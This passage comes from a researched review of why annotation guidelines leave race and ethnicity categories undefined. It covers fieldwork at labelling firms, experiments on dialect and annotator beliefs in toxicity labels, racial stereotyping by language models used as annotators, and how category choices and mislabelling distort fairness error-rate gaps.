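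## Why the history is left out: interviews and fieldwork

Leaked instructions show what a company told its annotators, but rarely why it left something out. Researchers have put that question, or similar ones, to annotators, their managers and the clients who order the labels. Some of the answers explain why annotators don't ask what a category means, and others explain why clients don't tell them.

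### Seven ethnicities in an email

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork in June and July 2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The researchers held 24 interviews with annotators and managers at these companies, managers of larger annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff of a Berlin company that uses labelled images. The Buenos Aires and Sofia companies both hired people with few other options. In Buenos Aires these were mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and in Sofia they were refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

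One client of the Sofia company wanted to train face recognition software for mobile phones. It supplied typical phone pictures, such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat, and emailed short instructions. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, then choose a sex (male or female), an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican".

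The client gave the age groups in years but did not define any of the ethnicities. Its list of ethnicities had no obvious category for someone from Nigeria or Vietnam. It also had no Middle Eastern option, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from that region. An annotator who saw a face like her own would have had to decide whether to label it "Caucasian".

The researchers kept asking the annotators how they chose labels. Ali, who managed the project and also labelled images, seemed surprised by the question. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said, then zoomed in on a face and pointed to the skin around the eyes to show how he recognised someone over 65. Nobody on the team had brought him a question about the project. The other annotators also found race, age and sex straightforward to label.

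Ali's demonstration was about age, so it doesn't explain how the team told Korean faces from Japanese ones. The interviews in Sofia were in English, which most of the annotators spoke at a low or intermediate level, and some gave simplified answers. An annotator with doubts might have lacked the words for them, or might not have wanted to share them with a visitor their boss had let in. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence that nobody on this team raised a question, but weaker evidence that nobody had doubts.

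Others at the company did see a problem. Eva, the founder, called the project one of her most "controversial" and thought it important to raise moral questions about such work, but she doubted that clients would spend time or money on them. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, thought the subject might be "too complicated to explain to refugees", because some staff lacked the vocabulary to translate the nuances.

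Anna also said she had never heard the refugees ask about it, which she attributed partly to a lack of curiosity. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since refugees have usually been sorted by nationality many times by officials. The language barrier and the pay are more likely explanations. The company paid its freelancers by the picture, so they earned nothing for time spent asking questions.

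### Whatever the client wants

In Buenos Aires, annotators took questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then a quality analyst and finally the client. In Sofia, Eva went to the client when her team was unsure, and said the team would "usually obey everything that they say". When Miceli and colleagues asked what "quality" meant, people at both companies and at the larger firms described it in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

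This habit persisted even when a client gave no categories. A large local corporation asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and invent its own categories for them. The team started with five, added others such as SUVs and pick-ups, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own. They found the freedom uncomfortable. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along."

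Deferring to the client makes sense when annotators label vehicles, because the client knows what it wants to count. A client that orders race labels also knows what its product needs, but it can't judge a stranger's race from their face any better than an annotator can. If annotators defer to it anyway, the labels will reflect the client's expectations, and its engineers will treat those labels as ground truth.

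Annotators often didn't know what their labels were for, especially in Sofia. Ali had never asked why another client wanted photographs of damaged cars. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose of a race label can't tell whether to record the race strangers see or the race the person would state.

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online labour platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people who order labels. They conclude that clients write their own worldview into the instructions, and that poverty and dependence leave workers no choice but to obey them.

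The Sofia annotators, by contrast, said they followed instructions because the labels seemed right. A worker who agrees with a label and one who can't risk objecting will both stay silent, so a visiting researcher may struggle to tell them apart. The Buenos Aires company paid the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left its workers well below the poverty line. Most of those interviewed in Sofia were satisfied with their pay, though many wanted steadier work.

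Clients also control less than these accounts suggest. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and outsourcing employees who collect and label images. They found that workers apply their own perspectives to identity categories, and that social biases can result when clients' instructions ignore this. Both the client and the annotators probably influenced the labels in the Sofia project. The client fixed the seven ethnicities, but the annotators had to use their own idea of what a "Latino" face looks like, and the client had no record of that idea.

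### Deadlines, quotas and the price of an explanation

Several annotators told Miceli and colleagues that their deadlines were hard to meet. Under that pressure they preferred clear instructions and short lists of labels. Nati said the client for the petrol station project would not pay for anyone to cross-check the results.

More recent accounts describe similar pressure elsewhere. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) reports that outsourcing companies in India set strict quotas for speed and accuracy, and that dashboards increasingly govern the work. Muskan, one of the workers, turned to this work after finding that other jobs had age limits or required fluent English or unpaid training. In Africa, a team working with a union of content moderators collected 81 questionnaires and observed the industry for nine months. Its study, *Mapping Data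 Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), describes the working conditions as precarious.

Such conditions give annotators a good reason not to stop and ask what a word means, but they don't explain as well why the client doesn't write the meaning down. If 50 annotators each spent five minutes reading a page of background, the reading would take about four hours in total and cost roughly $7 at the Buenos Aires wage. Most of the expense would be in finding someone who can write the page.

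For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people from universities and industry between November 2023 and March 2024. Each had built at least one dataset intended to be fair, and the interviewees said a lot about the cost of experts. One had offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label radiology data and still struggled to recruit them. At those rates, an eight-hour day would cost $600 to $800, which a large company could easily afford but a doctoral student might not.

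Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 also said limits such as cost and time kept them from using expert annotators regularly. All ten worked in North America, most of them on legal or educational material, so they don't represent commercial annotation firms.

Budgets also reflect priorities. One person told Zhao and colleagues that machine learning research treats data as a "second-class citizen", and another described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of their customers. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) found similar priorities in what the makers of computer vision datasets publish: they valued efficiency over care, and impartiality over any account of their own position. Many teams could probably afford a page of explanation but would rather spend the money on something else.

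### When disagreement looks like bad work

Eva thought labelling problems came mostly from misunderstood requirements or "different interpretations". When her annotators' labels were visibly inconsistent, the company called them in for "alignment meetings". Such meetings are a sensible way to agree on where a scratch on a car door ends, but with ethnicity labels they would teach everyone to make the same guess.

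Many practitioners know that disagreement can be informative but feel unable to act on it. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees said majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Yet paper reviewers may ask for agreement scores and treat a low score as a sign of poor data. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees spoke of "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Three others believed that some of their data were truly ambiguous, but they needed a single label for each item to use the data.

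Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. The practitioners had thoughtful views on why annotators' backgrounds matter, but rarely planned for a diverse group. One obstacle was that they could see little of how annotators were hired. They also tended to confuse diversity with bias, and so treat it as variation that needed correcting. Zhao and colleagues heard a similar complaint about hiring, that the companies supplying annotators may refuse to reveal who the annotators are.

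Annotators can lose money by disagreeing. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as mistakes and reject many annotators' work without paying for it. A worker who knows that a slur has a second meaning therefore has a reason to choose the answer she expects other annotators to give.

The pursuit of agreement explains why dissenting labels disappear better than it explains why the guidelines contain no history. Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so a team that wanted a high agreement score could explain a reclaimed slur and tell annotators how to label it. But a note that described both meanings of the slur and let annotators choose between them would probably lower the score, and teams that depend on the score will be tempted to leave such a note out.

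### Inherited lists

Some of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed had used categories they thought were inadequate. Two mentioned medical data with only two genders. Another said that an ideal scheme would be as detailed as possible, but that the available data and time had forced a coarser one.

Inventing a new scheme also makes a dataset harder to evaluate. One person who had built an unusually diverse collection of images from around the world found no comparable dataset to test it against, and said, "You are arguing in circles." A team that copies the labels of a well-known dataset avoids this problem.

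Copying to allow comparison is the best supported of these causes, because some researchers, including the team that labelled LAION-400M, also admit it in their papers.

But datasets that seem comparable in this way may not be. Six of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to reuse existing labels or guidelines, mainly because the concepts often lacked consistent definitions. A researcher who wants to compare the "Latino" columns of two datasets needs the definitions that the makers left out.

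A team that copies a list may also never notice that it had a choice. One person described such assumptions to Zhao and colleagues as "this stuff we swim in". Another, discussing a South Asian country, easily saw the assumption because "race does not manifest like it manifests for America" there. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) address the same issue among the technology workers who shape identity concepts in computer vision. Zhao and colleagues cite their work in arguing that people who build a dataset inevitably bring their own perspectives to it.

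Interviews are badly suited to detecting this cause, because people who take a category for granted can't report that they do. Ali's surprise at the researchers' question is better evidence of it than most of his reply.

### Law and the fear of a row

Several people told Zhao and colleagues that they worried about breaking laws they did not fully understand. One had worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy law prevented its release. Another consulted an intellectual property lawyer about what the team could store. A third pointed out that some countries may forbid asking annotators about parts of their personal lives.

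These rules help explain why many datasets come without information about the annotators, and why teams guess people's race instead of asking. They don't explain why categories lack definitions, since a client can tell annotators whom to count as "Latino" without collecting personal data about anyone.

Fear of controversy might explain the omission, but there is little direct testimony for it. One person told Zhao and colleagues that some audiences praised their definition of fairness while others thought it terrible, and that "there's no way to make everyone happy". A team that publishes a definition of race can expect the same reaction. Anna suspected that clients would prefer "an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions", but she was an intern guessing at other people's motives. Apple's removal of a passage on systemic racism would be a stronger example if the reason were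 known outside the company. People seldom admit to avoiding a subject out of fear, so the lack of testimony doesn't rule this cause out.

Commercial secrecy is easier to document. The client that ordered labels for damaged cars would not let Miceli and colleagues publish them, because it considered them a strategic advantage. A company that keeps its labels for dents and scratches secret is unlikely to show outsiders its guidance on race.

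### Who is on the team

Three of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees had based their labels or guidelines on established theories. They tended to have a background in social science. One team asked people who knew the relevant theory to rate how clear, concise and practical each label was, and how well it matched the theory. A team writing race labels could do the same with the help of a historian or sociologist. But this evidence comes from three people, and their projects were not specifically about race.

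Researchers trained in computing may not know what other fields have already worked out. One interviewee from machine learning said the team was learning practices that qualitative researchers already had. Another joked that political scientists had kept a useful annotation method to themselves. One person Zhao and colleagues interviewed could not remember ever seeing guidelines for collecting fair datasets. Several existed, but some had appeared outside the conferences that machine learning researchers usually follow. This suggests that cost is not the whole explanation, since a team can't reject guidance as too expensive if it has never heard of it.

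People can also end up making decisions about meaning that they weren't hired to make. One team working in Spanish and Arabic left some of its decisions about Spanish to the translators. A translator who has to find a Spanish equivalent for an American racial category will partly redefine it, perhaps without telling the team.

Some annotators already have the relevant knowledge. One person told Zhao and colleagues that annotators who knew the local architecture labelled buildings much better. But according to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), the people who order labels often have unexamined ideas about who the workers are and what they can do, and they rely on improvised qualification tests that disregard workers' expertise. The annotator who knew about the Dyke Marches would have been useful to whoever wrote the guidelines, but her employer would have learned only that the other annotators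 had outvoted her.

### How far to trust people's own reasons

Interviews can uncover reasons that dataset makers don't publish, such as Eva's worries about a project that her annotators found easy. They are less useful for working out which reason matters most, because many people would rather cite a tight budget or a demanding client than admit that the question never occurred to them.

Everyone Zhao and colleagues interviewed had tried to build a fair dataset, and most were from North America or Europe. They had probably thought about their categories more than most dataset makers have, so their accounts may understate how often people don't think about categories at all.

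Researchers can get access to annotation companies only if the companies allow it, and firms with something to hide can refuse. Miceli and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), which is based on 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres, required permission from headquarters.

Much of the fieldwork also has little to do with race or gender. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) drew on interviews with 25 annotators in India, most of whom specialised in images and video for the car industry. The Sofia face project, the closest match to the question, had a team of three annotators and a founder who checked their work. It is good evidence that a client can order race labels without defining them and without anyone objecting, but it can't show how common this is.

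To separate some of the causes, researchers could give teams a free, ready-made page explaining the categories the teams planned to use. If most teams added it to their guidelines, the effort or expense of writing one had probably been the main obstacle. If they ignored it, it is more likely that the categories seemed obvious or that clients didn't want the explanation.

### The case for short lists

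Practitioners have a reasonable defence of simple category schemes. One told Zhao and colleagues that a dataset can't be fully diverse in race, geography and everything else at once, because improving one makes another worse. A second wanted pictures from underrepresented places but had trouble finding people to take them. A third distinguished the real world from "what's experimentally valid and testable".

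A short list of racial categories leaves more photographs in each group, which makes error rates more reliable. Suppose a team has 1,000 photographs to test whether face recognition software works equally well for everyone. If it divides them evenly among five racial groups and two genders, each combination has 100 photographs. With 20 racial groups, each combination has only 25, and a single mistake changes its error rate by four percentage points, so the team could easily mistake chance for discrimination. Annotators also told Miceli and colleagues that fewer options made their work easier.

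This is a good argument for having few categories, but it doesn't justify leaving them undefined. The client in Sofia could have kept its seven ethnicities and added a sentence on where to put someone from Turkey or Nigeria. It had already defined "baby" as a child up to two years old.

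## Experiments on how context and annotators' backgrounds change labels

A client can easily add a sentence of context, but it is only worth writing if it changes how annotators label. The most direct test of this is in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers told some annotators that the tweets they were judging were probably in African American English, a family of dialects with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many African Americans use it, though not all of them or all the time, and some other people use it too.

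### Dialect and the label "offensive"

At the time, a small change of dialect could greatly change how moderation software scored a sentence. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the two sentences mean the same thing to a speaker of African American English.

To find out whether annotators were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues took two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The program was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data on race, so even this measure of dialect depends on the government's racial categories. Tweets with higher dialect scores were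 more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.36).

The larger collection also had a "hateful" label, which correlated more weakly with the dialect (0.14). Most of that correlation came from tweets containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. Without those tweets, it fell to 0.05, while the dialect's correlation with the "abusive" label rose slightly.

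These correlations don't prove that annotators made mistakes. The smaller collection consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary, so its tweets in African American English may be harsher than usual. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

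They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. For the label "abusive" in the larger collection, the figures were 26% and 5%. The researchers calculated these rates by taking the annotators' labels as correct, so if annotators were too quick to call the dialect offensive, the real rates of false alarms were higher.

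The pattern also appeared in tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was about 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a similar bias in all five. Davidson and Weber had helped make one of the collections that Sap and colleagues criticised.

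### Telling annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets from the two collections. Each worker saw the tweets in one of three conditions: the text alone, the text with a note that an AI system had classified the tweet as African American English, or the text with a note that its author was probably Black. Five workers judged each tweet under each condition, answering whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

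| What workers saw | Number of workers | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both notes significantly reduced the share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone. Only the note about race significantly changed how many tweets offended the workers themselves.

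The notes came with longer instructions, which said that some words are harmless when Black people use them and named the form of the n-word mentioned above and the suffix "-ass". There were also worked examples, including a tweet by a Black author, "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", labeled "not toxic". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing who wrote a tweet from the effect of reading the researchers' opinion of such tweets. This may not matter to a company that only wants different labels, but it makes the result weaker evidence that annotators reason differently once they know the social context.

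The dialect experiment is good evidence that a usage note can change labels. The note was short, like the definition that failed to raise agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but it named particular words and told workers something about the tweet they were labeling, which may be why it had more effect. It contained no history of the dialect or of other people's contempt for it, so nobody knows whether adding that history would have changed the labels further.

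A drop in "offensive" labels also does not necessarily mean the labels improved. The published results do not show whether the notes made workers more lenient towards real insults as well as harmless slang. About three quarters of the workers were White, and the researchers themselves say some may have answered cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced. The workers who saw the note about race judged more than 80 tweets each on average, so a few prolific workers could have influenced the results a lot.

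The method also depends on software that guesses an author's race from dialect. The software would miss a Black author who writes in standard English, so workers would see no note about race, and it might mistake a White teenager who has picked up the slang for a Black author. Workers could tick a box if they thought the guess was wrong, but they could judge only from the tweet.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites this finding as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text.

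### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators bring different beliefs to the same instructions. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were in African American English, five contained swearing, and five were hostile to Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" The participants also filled in questionnaires about their politics and attitudes.

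One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, including the belief that racial inequality no longer exists. Annotators who scored higher on it rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. Annotators' own race mattered far less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for White participants, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

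Part of that correlation is close to circular. One of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and anyone who agrees with that will score high on the questionnaire and see nothing wrong with the post. The result still matters for datasets, because a company rarely knows what its annotators believe. Some annotators may also lack information. The question about a White history month can seem fair to someone who doesn't know that Black History Month grew out of efforts to correct history teaching that neglected Black people. The study measured attitudes, not knowledge, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have changed that person's rating.

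The evidence on posts in African American English is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Among the 641 participants, the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and it held only for ratings of how racist the posts were. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found that annotators' politics had a clearer effect, especially on posts containing the reclaimed form of the n-word, which conservatives rated as more racist.

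Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. The larger study had only about 80 Black participants, so it could have missed a modest difference. But its results give little reason to think that hiring Black annotators would by itself have removed the bias in the 2019 datasets.

*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) found something similar for gender. The researchers had 43 British crowdworkers relabel posts from two existing datasets. Workers who favoured social hierarchies, or who thought women's demands had gone too far, marked fewer posts as sexist. Men's and women's labels did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

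These results are fragile because the workers' agreement was close to zero (alpha = 0.02). Oddly, workers with high scores for authoritarian attitudes marked significantly more posts as sexist than those with moderate scores, but workers with very high scores did not.

### Separate pools of raters

In 2021 Larimore and colleagues reported that White and non-White annotators rated tweets differently, especially on subjects such as police brutality and antiracist politics. Their dataset was fairly small. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison at Google and Jigsaw, published in 2022 as *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*

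The researchers had a contractor recruit three pools of young American raters. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen a third of the comments because they mentioned Black people and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

On average, the pools hardly differed. Control raters' odds of giving a comment a higher toxicity rating were about 4% lower than LGBTQ raters' and not significantly different from African American raters'. For threats, the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's, but raters rarely disagreed much about threats.

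These averages don't show that the two groups disagreed in both directions. One comment read, "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." All five control raters called it toxic and none of the African American raters did, presumably because they took it as sarcasm about a double standard. In another comment, the writer remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was Black and the victims were White. All five African American raters called that one toxic, and none of the control raters did.

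The African American and control pools differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale, on 12.4% of comments. Goyal and colleagues do not report how often two pools with the same background would differ that much, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was due to chance. If 3,000 of the comments were so contested that every answer was a coin toss, two pools of five would split perfectly on about six of them, with everyone in one pool giving one answer and everyone in the other giving the opposite. But chance probably doesn't explain all the disagreement, since 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments without large disagreements.

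The team then trained a model on each pool's ratings. They measured each model's performance by the probability that it would score a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Ratings used for training | HateCheck | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| African American pool | 0.71 | 0.91 |

No pool's ratings produced the best model on both tests. The model trained on African American raters' judgments was more likely than the control model to confuse harmless comments containing "gay" or "queer" with toxic ones. People may know more about insults to their own community but not about insults to others. The test on news comments is also not neutral. Ordinary raters supplied the answers counted as correct, so a model that had learned a minority's view would score lower wherever that view differed from theirs.

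*ModelCitizens* (2025) confirms that the direction of the difference depends on the group. It compared toxicity ratings by members of the group a text was about with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated texts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated texts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A company that hired more annotators from these communities would therefore get more "toxic" labels on some subjects and fewer on others.

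*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) revisits Larimore and colleagues' comparison, using 44,813 ratings of social media comments. It reports that the wording linked to higher hate speech ratings differed between White and non-White annotators, and warns against treating this difference as a fixed property of either group. The analysis groups all non-White annotators together, which might hide differences like the one *ModelCitizens* found between texts about Asian and Black people.

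### Group averages and individual annotators

In direct experimental tests, an annotator's race or gender has mostly been a poor guide to how she will label, even if groups differ on average.

A real difference between two groups of annotators can be no help in predicting an individual's answer. Suppose 60% of the annotators in one group find a post offensive, and 50% in another. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Without knowing an annotator's group, the best guess is that she finds the post offensive, which is right 55% of the time. With her group known, the best guess is right 60% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second, which still averages 55%.

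The difference between the groups can still change a dataset, because majority voting magnifies it. A majority of five annotators from the first group would label the post "offensive" 68% of the time, compared with 50% for five from the second. A company may therefore have good reason to care who is in its pool, even if it can't predict how any one annotator will label a post.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that each member of a group matches the group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group information adds to a model of individual annotators, using toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from their earlier labels. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education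 or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned annotators to groups at random.

Giving the model annotators' real groups worked no better than giving it random ones. On women's labels, it scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences were not significant for any attribute tested. Race was not tested, and the model already had about 20 labels from each person, so the result shows only that group information adds little once a person's past answers are available.

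Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) filled both gaps in *Beyond Demographics* by including race and testing predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. Their data had 147,297 labels from 2,614 Americans across five tasks, such as judging offensiveness and politeness. They trained a language model to predict each label from the text, with or without the annotator's age, gender, race and education.

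Demographic details improved the model's predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, though an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, the details made almost no difference. When the researchers compared people with common and unusual profiles, they found that nearly all the improvement came from people whose combination of details was unique, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The model had used the details to identify individual annotators. This also raises a privacy concern, since four ordinary facts were enough to single out some of them.

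Other studies also find that the text matters more than the annotator. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues analysed labels for sexism in English and Spanish tweets and found that annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for about 8% of the variation. In *Who and What?* (2026), no single characteristic of the annotators remained a reliable predictor of offensiveness ratings in either of two datasets, although age and political ideology together had a strong effect. Most of the effects that remained came from the wording, such as ethnic slurs. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes a Harvard study in which people largely agreed, whatever their race, that more aggressive tweets were more racist.

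Annotators' backgrounds may still matter. Most datasets mix obviously vile posts with obviously harmless ones, and nearly everyone can tell those apart, so the text is bound to account for most of the variation in labels. Backgrounds are more likely to matter for contested posts, which may be few. Goyal and colleagues' study fits this, because the pools of annotators agreed on average but split completely over particular remarks about race.

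The evidence counts against assuming from annotators' demographic profiles that they know about something, such as the Dyke Marches. An employer who wants that knowledge would do better to test for it or put it in the guidelines than to infer it from a demographic form.

### Language models as annotators

Many developers now use language models instead of people to label text. Developers can easily add context by describing the author or the annotator in every request. Using a model also raises the question of whose judgement it reproduces.

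Bias against African American English has carried over to language models used as annotators. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models' ratings of texts in this dialect and in standard English. Eighteen rated the dialect texts as slightly more toxic. All 19 rated them as less professional in tone, by a much larger margin, and rated their writers as less educated, although the dialect has consistent rules of its own and is not a sign of poor schooling. Testing only for toxicity would have missed most of this bias.

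When a prompt doesn't describe an annotator, models tend to match some groups' labels better than others'. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from GPT-4o and Claude, both since superseded, with those of human annotators. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. They were equally close to men's and women's. The racial gap is small, and annotators' backgrounds explained little of the overall difference between people and models.

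*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports the same default in 23 models that anyone can download. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini compared the full spread of answers instead of the average, because members of a group can disagree. In one example, four women and four men rated a comment attacking laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Both groups had the same average, but the men all chose one of two neighbouring points on the scale, while the women's answers ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

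Their score measures how far a model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match a group's answers:

s = 1 − EMD/4

EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The 4 is the largest possible distance on a five-point scale, and a perfect match scores 1. When the researchers asked one model to judge the comment as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". That is 1.3 steps from the four women's ratings, which gives a score of 0.67.

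Such requests often made the match worse. In chatbot-style models, which are further trained to follow instructions, adding an annotator's profile improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others, with the largest drop for Black annotators. On offensiveness, asking a model to judge as a Black person lowered the score by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. Asking it to judge as a Black woman lowered the score by 0.087.

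The reason seems to be stereotyping. The table compares, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings were from the overall average with how far the group's profile moved the chatbot-style models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift the profile caused |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
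| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women hardly differed from the average, yet the models treated them as easier to offend. A developer who relied on these answers would record a disagreement between men and women that was not present among the human annotators.

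Larger models matched human labels better overall but were no better at using a profile. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that describing an annotator often failed to bring models closer to human labels for sexism. Schäfer and colleagues also tried irrelevant details, such as a house number or a favourite colour. These sometimes changed the labels as much as race or gender did, though not in a consistent direction. So if adding a profile changes a model's labels, developers can't assume that the new labels reflect the views of the group described.

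In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They found that models can misrepresent a group and flatten it, making its members seem more alike than they are. Flattening is a particular problem for labels about race and gender. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, annotators from the same community often disagreed, and a model that gives one answer for the whole community removes that disagreement before anyone can take a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also warn that describing people only by an identity encourages the belief that the identity determines what they think.

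Occhipinti and colleagues did find that profiles usually helped models without the extra training in following instructions. These models moved closer to the judgements of every racial and gender group when given that group's profile. However, the improvement was small, and these models had started much further from human judgements than the chatbot-style ones.

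## How the choice of categories changes a fairness evaluation

In a fairness evaluation, a group's error rate is the percentage of its members the system gets wrong. The error-rate gap is the difference between two groups' error rates. If a face recognition program fails on 14% of one group and 5% of another, the gap is 9 percentage points. Different labels can produce a different gap even if the software and the photographs stay the same.

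### One "Asian" group or two

Suppose a developer tests software on 800 photographs of East Asian people and 200 of South Asian people. The software makes errors on 4% of the East Asian faces, which is 32 errors, and on 14% of the South Asian faces, which is 28. If the developer's categories have a single "Asian" option, the result is 60 errors in 1,000 photographs, or 6%. If the error rate for White people is 5%, the developer will report a gap of 1 percentage point. But the error rate for South Asian people is 9 points higher than for White people, and the rate for East Asian people is 1 point lower.

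The merged figure is an average weighted by group size, so it also depends on each group's share of the dataset. With 200 East Asian and 800 South Asian faces, the same software would have an "Asian" error rate of 12%, and the gap would be 7 points. The mix could easily vary by accident, because "Asian" often means South Asian in everyday British usage, while many Americans think first of East Asians. A British team and an American team could each collect 1,000 "Asian" faces, test the same software, and disagree about whether it has a problem.

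### People in the wrong group

Labelling mistakes can also make a gap look smaller. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and the software fails on 10% of group A and 2% of group B. Annotators put 20% of each group into the other, and their mistakes are unrelated to whether the software fails on a person. The measured error rates are then 8.4% for A and 3.6% for B, so the gap appears to be 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.

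| Label | People who belong there | People from the other group | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800, with 80 errors | 200, with 4 errors | 8.4% |
| B | 800, with 16 errors | 200, with 20 errors | 3.6% |

The measured gap is 4.8 points instead of 8. For two groups of equal size, where annotators misplace the same share *m* of each, the general rule is:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*m*)

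If *m* is one half, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the measured gap disappears. An evaluator who knows *m* can reverse the calculation, here by dividing 4.8 by 0.6. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) covers methods for improving estimates of disparities when group labels are unreliable. But finding *m* requires correct labels for at least some of the people, so someone must first decide what counts as a correct label.

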